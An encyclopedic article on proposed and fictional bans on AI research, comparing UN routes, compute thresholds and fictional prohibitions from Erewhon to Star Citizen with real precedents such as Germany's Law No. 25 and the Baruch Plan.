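# Bans on AI research in fiction and draft treaties, and the real precedents for banning a kind of research

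## What it means to ban research

A research ban is a rule against investigating something, as distinct from a rule against making, testing, selling or using the results. In some novels, games, policy scenarios and draft treaties, the United Nations (UN) or a group of governments imposes such a ban on artificial intelligence (AI). Real attempts to forbid or pause a kind of research go back to nuclear physics in the 1940s. Later attempts targeted genetic engineering, cryptography, human cloning, climate experiments and, in the 2020s, AI and mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life).

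Many rules that people call research bans forbid something narrower. A treaty may outlaw a weapon but leave scientists free to study it, and a government may stop funding experiments that private donors then pay for. Any comparison between an imagined AI ban and a real precedent therefore has to start with exactly what each one forbids.

### Research, development, testing, production and use

Research is the search for knowledge. Development turns that knowledge into a working product or weapon, which is then tested, produced in quantity, and used. A law can restrict any of these stages.

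The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids states to use chemical and biological weapons in war, but does not forbid studying, making or storing them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it left laboratories free to design warheads and factories free to build them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out production of the main gases that destroy the ozone layer. It let owners keep running old refrigerators and exempted small quantities for laboratory use.

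The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is an example of a ban on development. It orders all states to outlaw the developing, manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, transporting, transferring and using of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. The list does not include research, so it covers a microbiologist who packs anthrax spores into a bomb but not one who only studies how anthrax spreads.

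Laws that restrict research itself are harder to find. One example dates from December 2006, when the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment (the process that makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, taken further, in bombs), "including research and development". *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), the United Nations' press account of the meeting, includes the full order. Other states could still sell Iran finished fuel containing low-enriched uranium for one common type of reactor, so Iran could use enriched uranium even though it could not lawfully research how to produce it.

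Research and development are unusually hard to separate in AI. A chemist can study a toxin for years without building a weapon, but an AI researcher often trains a model to find out what it can do, and the trained model is already the product. A ban on development would therefore stop some experiments too, even if its drafters meant to allow research.

### Superintelligence, FLOP and compute thresholds

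Proposals to restrict AI often target superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This term describes a result, and a ban that took effect only once someone had achieved it would come too late, so drafters need a legal definition based on something an inspector can measure beforehand.

The usual candidate is computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the number of FLOP used to train a model measures the scale of the training. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) by the number of words and word fragments in its training text, and then by six. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of text, the result is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

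A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover that model, but one of 10^25 would not. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But computation is only a proxy for ability. Researchers keep finding methods that get the same performance from less computation, and they can often test a new method in runs far below any plausible threshold. A compute threshold by itself therefore restricts only large experiments. A government that wanted to stop the search for better methods would need a separate rule, which would be much harder to enforce.

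### The forms a restriction takes

The mildest form is the voluntary moratorium, in which researchers agree among themselves to suspend a line of work. ("Moratorium" alone means any suspension meant to be temporary, including one imposed by law.) Scientists can start a voluntary moratorium within weeks, without waiting for legislation. It binds only those who accept it, and a scientist who breaks it faces no legal penalty but risks the disapproval of colleagues and perhaps trouble with journals.

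A funding ban is nearly as easy to impose, because a government needs no inspectors to stop paying for a kind of research. It can come close to prohibition in a field that depends on public grants. But it leaves private funding legal, so it would achieve little in advanced AI, where companies pay for most of the expensive work.

Licensing makes research unlawful without a permit. The authority that grants the permit can attach conditions, inspect the laboratory and withdraw permission. Licensing suits dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm, because officials can approve one project and refuse another. To do this, they must understand the projects well enough to tell them apart.

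Secrecy restricts who may learn about the work. It can feel like a ban to an outside scientist, because colleagues stop publishing and the government classifies results, but the research may be growing fast inside the secret programme. Secrecy therefore doesn't address the concerns of people who fear the technology itself rather than its spread to rivals.

A criminal prohibition punishes violations with fines or prison. It applies to private laboratories and private funding, but only within the country, so researchers may move abroad. A treaty addresses that problem, but it binds states, so each government that joins must pass its own laws before the treaty's rules apply to scientists. A treaty may also contain a research exemption, a clause that lets scientific study continue under a wider ban. In practice, governments combine these forms. For example, a government could join a treaty, implement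 it through a criminal statute, and include in that statute a licensing scheme for permitted work.

### A motion in the General Assembly

Suppose a government submits a draft resolution to the UN calling for all states to prohibit AI research. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, part of a guide to UN procedure, the sponsor introduces the text at a formal meeting and the members adopt it by consensus or by a vote. The resolution's effect depends almost entirely on which body adopts it.

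Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Article 18 of the United Nations Charter requires two-thirds of the members present and voting for recommendations on international peace and security, and a simple majority for most other matters. The number of votes needed therefore depends on how the sponsor frames the motion. If every member voted for or against, a motion framed around AI research as a danger to peace would need 129 votes, and one framed around science policy would need 97. Abstentions do not count as votes, so fewer could be enough in either case.

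Sponsors of a UN General Assembly resolution usually try to avoid a vote, because states that did not vote for a text are less likely to act on it and the Assembly cannot force them to. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, which means that no state asked for a vote, though some may still dislike parts of the text.

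The main limit of this route is that, under Articles 10 and 11 of the Charter, the General Assembly makes only recommendations. A recommendation to prohibit AI research would bind nobody, including the states that voted for it, and a state that refused would face criticism but no legal penalty. The Assembly's 2005 declaration against human cloning and its March 2024 resolution on AI are also non-binding. If a veto had blocked the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly could recommend collective measures, a power it has claimed since its "Uniting for peace" resolution of 1950. But these too would be recommendations, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*.

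The Assembly does bind its members on a few internal matters. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists the UN budget, certain elections, and the admission, suspension and expulsion of members. So the Assembly could set up a UN office to monitor AI research and require every member to help pay for it, but it could not require laboratories to admit the office's staff. Its recommendations can also have a slower legal effect. The Institut de Droit International (1987), an association of international lawyers, concluded that the Assembly cannot make rules that bind states in their dealings with one another, but that its recommendations can contribute to the development of international law.

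### A decision of the Security Council

Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all member states agree to carry out the decisions of the 15-member Security Council. Chapter VII sets out the Council's powers over threats to peace. Before using them to stop AI research, the Council would have to find, under Article 39, that the research threatens the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat. In Resolution 1540, the Council applied the term to a general danger, the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains in a briefing paper that this finding allowed the Council to lay down binding rules. A similar finding about AI would be more a political decision than a legal one.

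The resolution would need nine votes to pass, and a negative vote from any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would defeat it. An abstention would not, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* notes. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* describes a 2020 resolution that passed with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining. China and the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, would therefore not have to vote for the resolution, as long as neither voted against it.

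The order would bind every member state, but it would reach companies and universities only through national law. Resolution 1540 worked this way, specifying what governments had to prohibit and leaving them to write the statutes. Although it binds every state, the duty to legislate concerns only "non-State actors", which the UN Security Council defined as people or bodies not acting under the lawful authority of any state. An AI resolution with the same wording would not cover government laboratories or, arguably, any company that held a government licence for its research.

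If a state refused, the UN Security Council could cut its trade, transport and communications under Article 41 and, if that proved inadequate, use armed force under Article 42. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran after such a refusal. In July 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, including research, which made mandatory an earlier requirement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate. Iran did not comply, and in December the Council voted unanimously for sanctions. Iran's representative called the demand unlawful because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear research. Three months later the Council widened the sanctions and repeated the order, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007), while Iran's foreign minister said that pressure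 would not change its policy.

The Council's unanimous, legally binding order to Iran to stop one kind of research did not stop it in those months. A permanent member such as China or the United States would be in a far stronger position than Iran, because it could veto sanctions against itself. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on Chapter VII measures. A permanent member could also block its own suspension or expulsion from the UN, because both need the Council's recommendation.

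### A negotiated treaty

The motion could instead ask governments to negotiate a treaty banning AI research. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making and ending treaties. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, unless they choose another rule by the same majority. Adoption only fixes the wording. Each state then decides whether to consent to the treaty, usually by signing and later ratifying it, and the treaty takes effect on the terms it sets. A signatory that has not yet ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The process can be slow. The Vienna Convention itself grew out of General Assembly resolutions of 1966 and 1967 and entered into force in 1980.

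A state that refuses to join a treaty has no obligations under it, however many others have joined. The members could not force it to join, because a treaty is void if a state's agreement was obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. This is the central weakness of banning AI research by treaty, because companies and scientists could move to a country that has not joined, and that country could receive them without violating the treaty.

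If a member breaches the treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets the other parties agree unanimously to suspend or end it, either with the offender alone or for everyone. A single party may also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one where a serious breach by one member radically changes the position of all. A ban on AI research would plausibly fit that description, since governments would have accepted it on the understanding that no rival was pulling ahead. One proven violation might then allow every other member to suspend its obligations. Drafters can write different consequences into the treaty, and they would have good reason to do so for AI.

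### Five questions for any ban

The three UN routes would produce very different bans from the same sentence, "all states shall prohibit AI research", and that sentence leaves most of a ban's content open. Five questions help to compare bans, whether they come from a novel, a treaty or a meeting of scientists.

"AI research" might include a student's exercise, work on a program that predicts the shape of proteins, or a study of how to make AI safer. A workable ban has to define the forbidden part by method, purpose or scale, and specify what remains lawful.

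A research ban may bind the scientists who agreed to it, the recipients of one government's grants, everyone on a country's territory, the parties to a treaty, or all UN members. It matters just as much whom the ban does not bind, and whether that includes military laboratories.

Parties to a ban check that others comply through inspections, declarations and measurements, together called verification. In Iran's case the Council gave this task to the IAEA, which had decades of practice and physical things to look for, such as uranium and the machines that enrich it. Yet in December 2006 the Council noted that, after more than three years of effort, the agency still could not give assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. An inspector looking for an AI experiment on a few ordinary computers would have much less evidence to work with.

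Individuals who breach a ban can face anything from a damaged reputation or a lost grant to prison, and states can face sanctions or military action. Somebody also has to decide that a breach has occurred, and a penalty that needs the offender's consent or vote is a weak threat.

A ban may lapse on a fixed date, end when some condition is met, or continue until the parties repeal it. Members may also have a right to leave. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention generally allows a state to withdraw only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. In its order to Iran, the Security Council promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended its enrichment work, and to end them once Iran had fully complied, but it set no date on which the research could lawfully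 start again.

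## Bans on AI research in fiction

Fictional bans on intelligent machines are older than computers. In Samuel Butler's 1872 satire *Erewhon*, a professor convinces his country that its machines are evolving and will one day rule its people. The Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years and forbid further invention. They settle on the 271-year cutoff after years of argument over whether to spare a type of mangle, a device that squeezes water out of laundry. Later stories with similar bans mostly leave out the debate over what to prohibit.

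### Ten bans, from Asimov to *Star Citizen*

In Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin recalls that most governments banned robots from Earth between 2003 and 2007 for every purpose except scientific research. The manufacturer survives by selling robots for work on other planets. Trade unions object to competition for jobs, and some religious groups object to the machines themselves. The arrival in 2002 of a robot that can both move about and speak finally prompts the ban, without any disaster.

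Calvin's dates could mean that the ban lasted only four years, which is the interpretation on TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling conventions. More likely, they mark the period when governments adopted it one after another, because Earth still bans robots in stories set much later. In one of these, a politician accuses a candidate for mayor of being a robot, and the candidate invokes his right to privacy to avoid an X-ray. By the end of the book, giant stationary computers manage the world economy, apparently legally, because the ban covers only robots.

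In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), the ban is a religious commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." It dates from the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt lasting nearly a century in which people destroyed their computers. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* points out that the rebels feared the ruling class that controlled the machines more than they feared the machines themselves. The magazine Plough traces the revolt's name to Butler and *Erewhon*. The commandment covers ordinary computers too, so specially trained people do the calculating. It has no inspectorate or expiry date, and it has held for thousands of years when the novel opens.

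In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), AIs are legal and companies own them, but they may not become too powerful or self-aware. *Turing Police*, a LitCharts study guide entry, describes the international agency that monitors them. Its officers work under treaties, and every AI carries a device that can destroy it if it starts to make itself smarter. According to the William Gibson Wiki, the officers start investigating a plot by the AI Wintermute after they notice that the operator of an illegal clinic has applied for seven basic patents and controls three medical research groups. Wintermute had given him new surgical techniques in exchange for his services.

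In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the Turing police arrest the hacker Case for conspiracy to augment an AI, so the novel's law covers what people do to a machine after it has been approved. In *Turing Police*, an essay on the novel, Mark Pesce sees a similar difficulty in current rules that sort AI models into tiers, because other software can raise a model above the tier regulators assigned it.

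The role-playing game *Cyberspace*, which *History of Cyberpunk RPGs Part One* (2017) dates to 1989, borrows heavily from Gibson. In its version of 2090, the United Nations forbids the development of true AI, and an agency called TRAIL enforces the ban worldwide. Characters have scores for their mental abilities, and according to TV Tropes' *Cyberspace*, TRAIL tolerates an AI whose scores do not exceed 100, the human limit. People drafting real bans have no such score and must use measures such as training computation.

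Ken MacLeod's *The Star Fraction* (1995) comes closer to a ban on research itself. After a third world war, a combined power called the US/UN lets many tiny states govern themselves but enforces a few laws of its own, some of them secret. Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (41)*, lists AI and the enhancement of human intelligence among the prohibited lines of research. Secrecy is odd in a research ban, since scientists cannot deliberately avoid a subject they don't know is forbidden. One of the main characters gets into trouble for her work on memory drugs. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Star Fraction*, identifies her pursuers as Stasis, the US/UN's technology police. The penalties can go far beyond arrest. Orbit Books, the novel's publisher, describes a space force preparing its laser weapons for the emergence of the Watchmaker, financial software that may have become an AI.

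The television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2003) opens forty years after a war between humans and the Cylons, robots they had built. The human colonies have banned AI research, and for a long time they also banned networked computers, which the Cylons could take over. A famous scientist calls the research ban outdated in a television interview, while a Cylon spy uses him to get into the colonies' defence computers. The research ban never applied to the Cylons, who had left human territory. The commander of the *Galactica* still refuses to network his ship's computers after the colonies have lifted the ban on networking, and according to TV Tropes, this is why the ship survives the Cylon attack.

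In Iain M. Banks's *The Algebraist* (2004), several neighbouring interstellar empires ban AI after a machine war, and a government department hunts down the surviving AIs. The authorities still build AIs for emergencies. In the game *Mass Effect* (2007), a council of alien species forbids anyone to create a true AI but permits "virtual intelligences", programs that cannot become self-aware or learn beyond their design. TV Tropes traces the law to a revolt by the geth, machines that killed millions of their makers.

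*Star Trek: Picard* (2020) most clearly separates research from development. After androids destroy the shipyards on Mars, the Federation bans synthetic life-forms. Scientists may still publish theories and run simulations about them, but may not build any. The ban does not cover intelligent holograms, even though several help run a starship.

The online space game *Star Citizen* has the most complete statute. Its *AI Research and Production Restriction Act*, described in an entry on the game's Roberts Space Industries website, defines AI as anything that can "convincingly imitate intelligent Human behavior". The law bars government funding and the sale of AI products, and it requires the Senate's approval for private research, which the Senate can revoke at any time. A committee supervises approved research. Offenders face 15 to 20 years in prison, and institutions that knowingly help them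 face fines and the seizure of assets. In real law, this would be a licensing scheme with a funding ban, though players call it "the AI ban".

| Work | What the ban forbids | Whom it binds | Detection | Consequence | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I, Robot* (1950) | Using robots on Earth, except for research | People in most countries | No inspectorate; accusation by a rival | Sales move off Earth | No date; still in force decades later |
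| *Dune* (1965) | Making a machine like a human mind | All believers | No inspectorate; a shared taboo | Religious condemnation | No end date |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | Augmenting an AI | AIs, owners and helpers | Registry, patents, share ownership | Arrest; destruction of the AI | No end date; one AI escapes |
| *Cyberspace* (1989) | Making an AI smarter than a human | Everyone on Earth | TRAIL's agents | Action by TRAIL | Still in force in 2090 |
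| *The Star Fraction* (1995) | Research on AI and enhanced intelligence | People in the small states | Spy satellites, technology police | Pursuit; orbital lasers | Revolution against the US/UN |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2003) | AI research | The human colonies, not the Cylons | None shown | None shown | Cylons destroy the colonies |
| *The Algebraist* (2004) | AIs | Several empires, with exceptions for themselves | A department that hunts AIs | Destruction of the AI | Still in force |
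| *Mass Effect* (2007) | Creating a true AI | Species under the council | Chance discovery | Blacklisting, in one case | Still in force in the sequels |
| *Star Trek: Picard* (2020) | Making synthetic life | The Federation | Official enforcement, plus a secret cabal | Loss of the field; murder by the cabal | Repeal, once the truth comes out |
| *Star Citizen* | Unapproved research; any sale | The whole human state | Committee supervision of approved work | Prison, fines, seizure | No end date; waivers from 2951 |

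Half of these rules cover making, using or improving machines and leave open whether anyone may study them. Of these works, only *The Star Fraction*, *Battlestar Galactica* and *Star Citizen* clearly restrict research. A simple research ban also appears in the strategy game *Stellaris*, where an ancient empire forbids younger ones to research self-aware AI and attacks any that disobey.

### The missing debate

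Very few works show the United Nations, or anything like it, debating such a ban. *Cyberspace* mentions the UN's prohibition only as background. In *Star Citizen*, the law passes in a "landslide vote" soon after the founding of the United Nations of Earth in 2380, but that body is a world government with a senate. The game's history includes no speeches or vote count.

In *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of animated films connected with *The Matrix*, robots flee persecution, found their own nation and send ambassadors to the UN to ask for membership. The delegates refuse, and war follows. They vote on whether to admit machines that already exist and do not consider AI research. Some amateur fiction written since the release of ChatGPT imagines a UN programme that caps the size of AI training runs and uses military strikes against governments that defy it. These stories begin after the decision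 to create the programme. Policy scenarios such as *AI 2040: Plan A* are a separate genre and belong with the real proposals of the 2020s.

As a result, fiction offers little on how governments with opposed interests might agree to a ban, which is the hardest step in real life. Almost no stories deal with holdout states or a veto by a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Butler's passage about the laundry machine remains one of the better treatments of how legislators choose a threshold.

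### What triggers a ban, and who breaks it

Most fictional bans follow a catastrophe, and TV Tropes includes a robot war in its definition of the convention. In the Japanese series *Macross*, governments ban AI research and development after a rogue AI briefly takes control of most minds on Earth. In Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's Noon Universe novels, a machine frightens its engineers so badly in four minutes of operation that nobody builds another, although the law applies only to that machine. Asimov and Gibson are exceptions because neither uses a massacre to explain why governments acted.

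The official account of the catastrophe behind a fictional ban is often doubtful. Nobody in *Star Citizen* knows whether the AI piloting a lost colony ship caused its disappearance, but politicians won elections by promising to ban AI anyway. An AI in *The Algebraist* claims that the ruling power staged the provocations that led to the machine war. In *Picard*, a secret Romulan cabal arranged the attack on Mars because it wanted the ban. Given these plots, it is reasonable to ask of any law passed after a disaster whether anyone established the cause first.

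The people and organizations that break the bans are usually powerful. Corporations shelter illegal AIs in *Cyberspace*, and a wealthy family firm owns the two AIs that merge in *Neuromancer*. Often the enforcers break the bans too. In *Star Citizen*, the government used the secrecy that the ban made possible to run its own dangerous AI research, which became known when files on its Project Overlord were declassified. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, the leaders of the church that forbids AI secretly serve AIs. The Imperium in the game *Warhammer 40,000* bans thinking machines, but its engineers get round the ban by calling the ones in their tanks "machine spirits".

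Lone scientists break the rules as well. One in *Picard* moves to a remote planet and keeps building androids, and a man in *Mass Effect: Andromeda* builds an AI to try to save his dying wife. *Mass Effect 2* shows how trust in a ban can make people less watchful. A private extremist group puts a true AI aboard its warship, and outsiders take it for a legal program because they assume nobody would be reckless enough to install an illegal one.

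Characters can also escape a ban when laws vary from place to place. The role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* is set after self-improving AIs have devastated Earth. According to its rulebook, as quoted on the gaming site The Alexandrian, AIs free to improve themselves are illegal in many settlements and heavily regulated in others. Some settlements around Saturn and in the asteroid belt treat AIs of roughly human ability as equals, so such an AI can live freely by moving there.

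Authors disagree about whether the bans are wise. Calvin calls Earth's rejection of robots "stupid and unnecessary", though she has spent her career at the company that makes them. According to TV Tropes, *The Algebraist* treats its ban as ill-conceived and hypocritical. *Battlestar Galactica* rewards the most cautious man in the fleet. In *Picard*, the ban is repealed as a mistake, yet in the season's final episodes a group of androids comes close to summoning machines that would wipe out organic life. MacLeod makes the enforcers in *The Star Fraction* oppressive, but the novel also contains an AI that may act as a doomsday machine. SF Encyclopedia's *MacLeod, Ken* describes his books as places for debate rather than preaching, and this one leaves the reader with some sympathy for both sides.

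### Why the ban has to break

If everyone in a novel obeys its law against AI, the law gives the characters nothing to do. The hero has to find or build an illegal machine, or at least be accused of it. The plot needs a violation just as a detective novel needs a murder, so violations in fiction are not evidence of how often people would break a real ban.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose that one ban in ten fails, and that writers are twenty times as likely to build a plot around a failed ban as around one that holds. Out of 100 possible bans, the 10 failures would then inspire 200 stories for every 90 about the successes. About 69% of the stories would show a failure, although 90% of the bans had worked. The calculation still overstates the value of fiction as evidence, because it assumes that writers choose among real cases, when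 they invent both the law and its outcome.

A story can also need its ban to hold. Popular Science observes that the Butlerian Jihad let Herbert avoid the subject of future AI and concentrate on power and social structure. The setting of *Dune* depends on the prohibition, so it lasts for thousands of years across countless planets with no inspectors to enforce it. It would be a mistake to cite the novel as proof that a real ban can last.

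Stories are more useful for finding specific weaknesses in a law. The stationary computers in *I, Robot* show how a law written around robots can miss a more powerful machine of another shape. Critics of the law in *Star Citizen* complain that its definition is broad enough to obstruct better autopilots and interactive toys. A real statute could have either flaw, but the stories are not evidence of how often this happens.

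### Science fiction in law and policy

Fiction can influence people even when it is poor evidence. Contreras (2022), a law professor, argues in *Science Fiction and the Law* that policymakers draw on personal experience as well as formal analysis, as when a legislator considering mortgage reform thinks of her own monthly payments. People have little experience of new technologies, and Contreras thinks science fiction helps to fill this gap in the intuitions of judges, legislators and citizens. He notes how readily people mention HAL and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, when they think about AI. He also counts eight science fiction films among the twenty highest-grossing of all time, after adjusting for inflation. This evidence shows that science fiction has a huge audience, but not that any judge or legislator decided differently because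 of a film.

Helberger, Poort and Makhortykh (2020), in *Four tales of sci-fi and information law*, have more direct evidence. They quote a motion for a European Parliament resolution on robotics, which treats Asimov's Laws as rules for the people who design, make and run robots, on the ground that nobody can turn the laws into machine code. Asimov's Laws are three fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. The paper also cites a 2017 report on robot ethics by a UNESCO commission, whose section on the history of robots refers often to Mary Shelley, Karel Čapek and Asimov. The drafters of both documents clearly drew on fiction. But the motion used Asimov's rules for building safe robots, not the bans that governments impose on robots in his stories, and a reference in a preamble may be decoration rather than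 a cause of the policy.

Asimov's best-documented influence was to encourage the building of robots. Roger Clarke, who has written on Asimov's Laws and information technology, cites an account in which Joseph Engelberger, builder of the first industrial robot, attributed his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. The memory cannot be exact, because Engelberger was about 25 when the book came out, but he could have read the stories as a teenager in magazines, which had been printing them since 1940. He later asked Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual.

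In 2024 the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the South Korean government held a contest for writers and artists aged 13 to 29, which drew 236 entries. The rules asked for stories set in 2145, when AI would be integral to military operations worldwide, which left little room for stories about a successful ban. The winners presented their work at an intergovernmental summit on military AI in Seoul. In a foreword to UNODA's *Youth and Peace in the Age of AI* (2024), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the winning stories "blueprints for peace", but the collection's introduction names no policy that resulted from them.

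## Nuclear research and testing from 1939

### Physicists withhold their papers

In early 1939, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that a uranium nucleus can break apart when a neutron strikes it, a process physicists soon named fission. If each fission released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one first. In February he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a fission group in Paris, not to publish any measurements of these neutrons.

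Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi asked an American journal to hold back two papers from their university, Columbia. Joliot-Curie's group published its result in March anyway and refused to stop publishing. Its refusal ended the moratorium within weeks, and the Columbia papers came out in April.

The next attempt at secrecy worked better because it was organized through the journals. In 1940, at Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. That June, two physicists in California published their discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Authors could keep their claim to a discovery because the journals recorded when each paper arrived.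 Some of the papers were published in 1946.

German physicists measured impure graphite, concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's unpublished figure might have corrected them, though historians disagree about how much it would have mattered, since German officials also weighed the cost of purifying graphite. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that the Americans must be working on a bomb. American physicists were doing far more fission research than before they stopped publishing it.

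### Research bans in occupied Japan and Germany

After the war, the victors banned the research itself. In November 1945, American troops destroyed Japan's cyclotrons (spiral particle accelerators) in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto, and dumped the Tokyo machines in the sea. Yoshio Nishina, who had built the Tokyo machines, had received permission only weeks earlier to use them for biology and medicine. American scientists protested, and the US Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, conceded that the order had been a mistake.

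A year later, American officials proposed a more careful rule in the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix “B” of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946). It would forbid research in Japan aimed at producing bomb material but allow "minute quantities" for basic science and teaching. Nishina's old institute completed a new cyclotron in 1952, the year the occupation ended.

The Control Council, through which American, British, French and Soviet commanders jointly governed Germany, signed a full statute, *Law No. 25, Control of Scientific Research*, on 29 April 1946. The law treated fundamental research differently from applied research. It defined fundamental research as exploratory work towards "the discovery of new knowledge", and banned it outright if it was "of a wholly or primarily military nature". Other fundamental research was unlawful only if it needed installations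 whose size or special construction would make them valuable for military work. Like a compute threshold, this second test depended on equipment, which an inspector can see, and did not restrict theoretical work that needed none.

The Control Council drew up lists for applied research. Schedule A, the prohibited list, begins with "Applied nuclear physics" and also includes aircraft design, rockets, shipbuilding, radar and electronic methods of coding. Schedule B lists research that needed written permission, including ball bearings, synthetic rubber and "Radioactivity other than for medical purposes". A German physicist could therefore still do basic research on the atomic nucleus after notifying the authorities in writing, but could not try to turn the results into a reactor.

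All other research had to be done in an authorised laboratory. Each laboratory had to submit a technical report every four months naming the problems studied, their possible uses and the source of the money. The Control Council also required an annual report in plain language and the registration of all technical staff. It ordered the removal of senior scientists who had been active Nazis, but past weapons work alone was not grounds for dismissal. The head of each laboratory was responsible for what happened in it. Offenders faced up to five years in prison or, under the Control Council's heavier penalties, hard labour and, in serious cases, death.

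The CIA's *Research Establishments*, a catalogue note, records a complete set of the applications and reports that German laboratories in the American zone filed from 1946 to 1948. The reporting system worked, but these records cannot show whether anyone did forbidden research without reporting it. Few regimes have been better placed to find out, since the inspectors' armies occupied the country. The ban stopped work in Germany, but much of the expertise was used elsewhere because the same powers were hiring German weapons experts. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 German specialists and their families east in a single operation, and the United States was recruiting rocket engineers.

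Law No. 25 had no expiry date and lapsed with the occupation. In 1949 the western powers handed most powers of government to the new West German state, but the occupation statute printed in the Federal Register (1949) let them keep control of disarmament, including "related fields of scientific research". Their remaining controls ended in May 1955, when West Germany became largely sovereign, and the Soviet Union annulled the Control Council's laws in East Germany that September. West Germany had by then promised not to manufacture atomic weapons on its territory, a much narrower commitment that did not restrict what its physicists could study.

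### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to remove atomic weapons from national armaments. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, made the first proposal on 14 June, when its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He took most of it from a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had written for the State Department that spring.

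Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under its control. It would manage all plants that produced dangerous quantities of bomb material and own their output. Governments and companies could run research reactors, make radioactive tracers for medicine and generate some power, but only under licence from the Authority.

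The Baruch Plan would have barred every nation from research on atomic explosives and required an international body, the Authority, to carry on that research alone. Baruch argued that only the world's best-informed agency could recognise misuse or decide where dangerous work began, and he expected that boundary to move as science advanced.

This monopoly would also have simplified inspection. If governments may run enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to work out what each plant is for. Under Baruch's rule, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, a government's mere possession of such a plant would have been a clear violation. Inspectors would also have needed free access, and would have learned much from their daily work in mines and plants. Secret theoretical work on bomb design would still have been hard to find, but nobody could have turned it into a weapon without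 uranium.

Baruch went further than the Acheson-Lilienthal report on penalties. He wanted the treaty to fix punishments in advance for five offences, from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

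Under the last element, the system would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban first and talks on control later. A telegram from the US ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), relays the Soviet press account of his proposed agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Gromyko's draft gave states three months to destroy their bombs, left each government to punish offenders under its own laws, and kept the veto.

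On 30 December 1946, ten of the Commission's 12 members voted for a report based on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed approval of its reports in June 1948. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November by 40 votes to 6, but the endorsement had no legal effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly dissolved the Commission in 1952.

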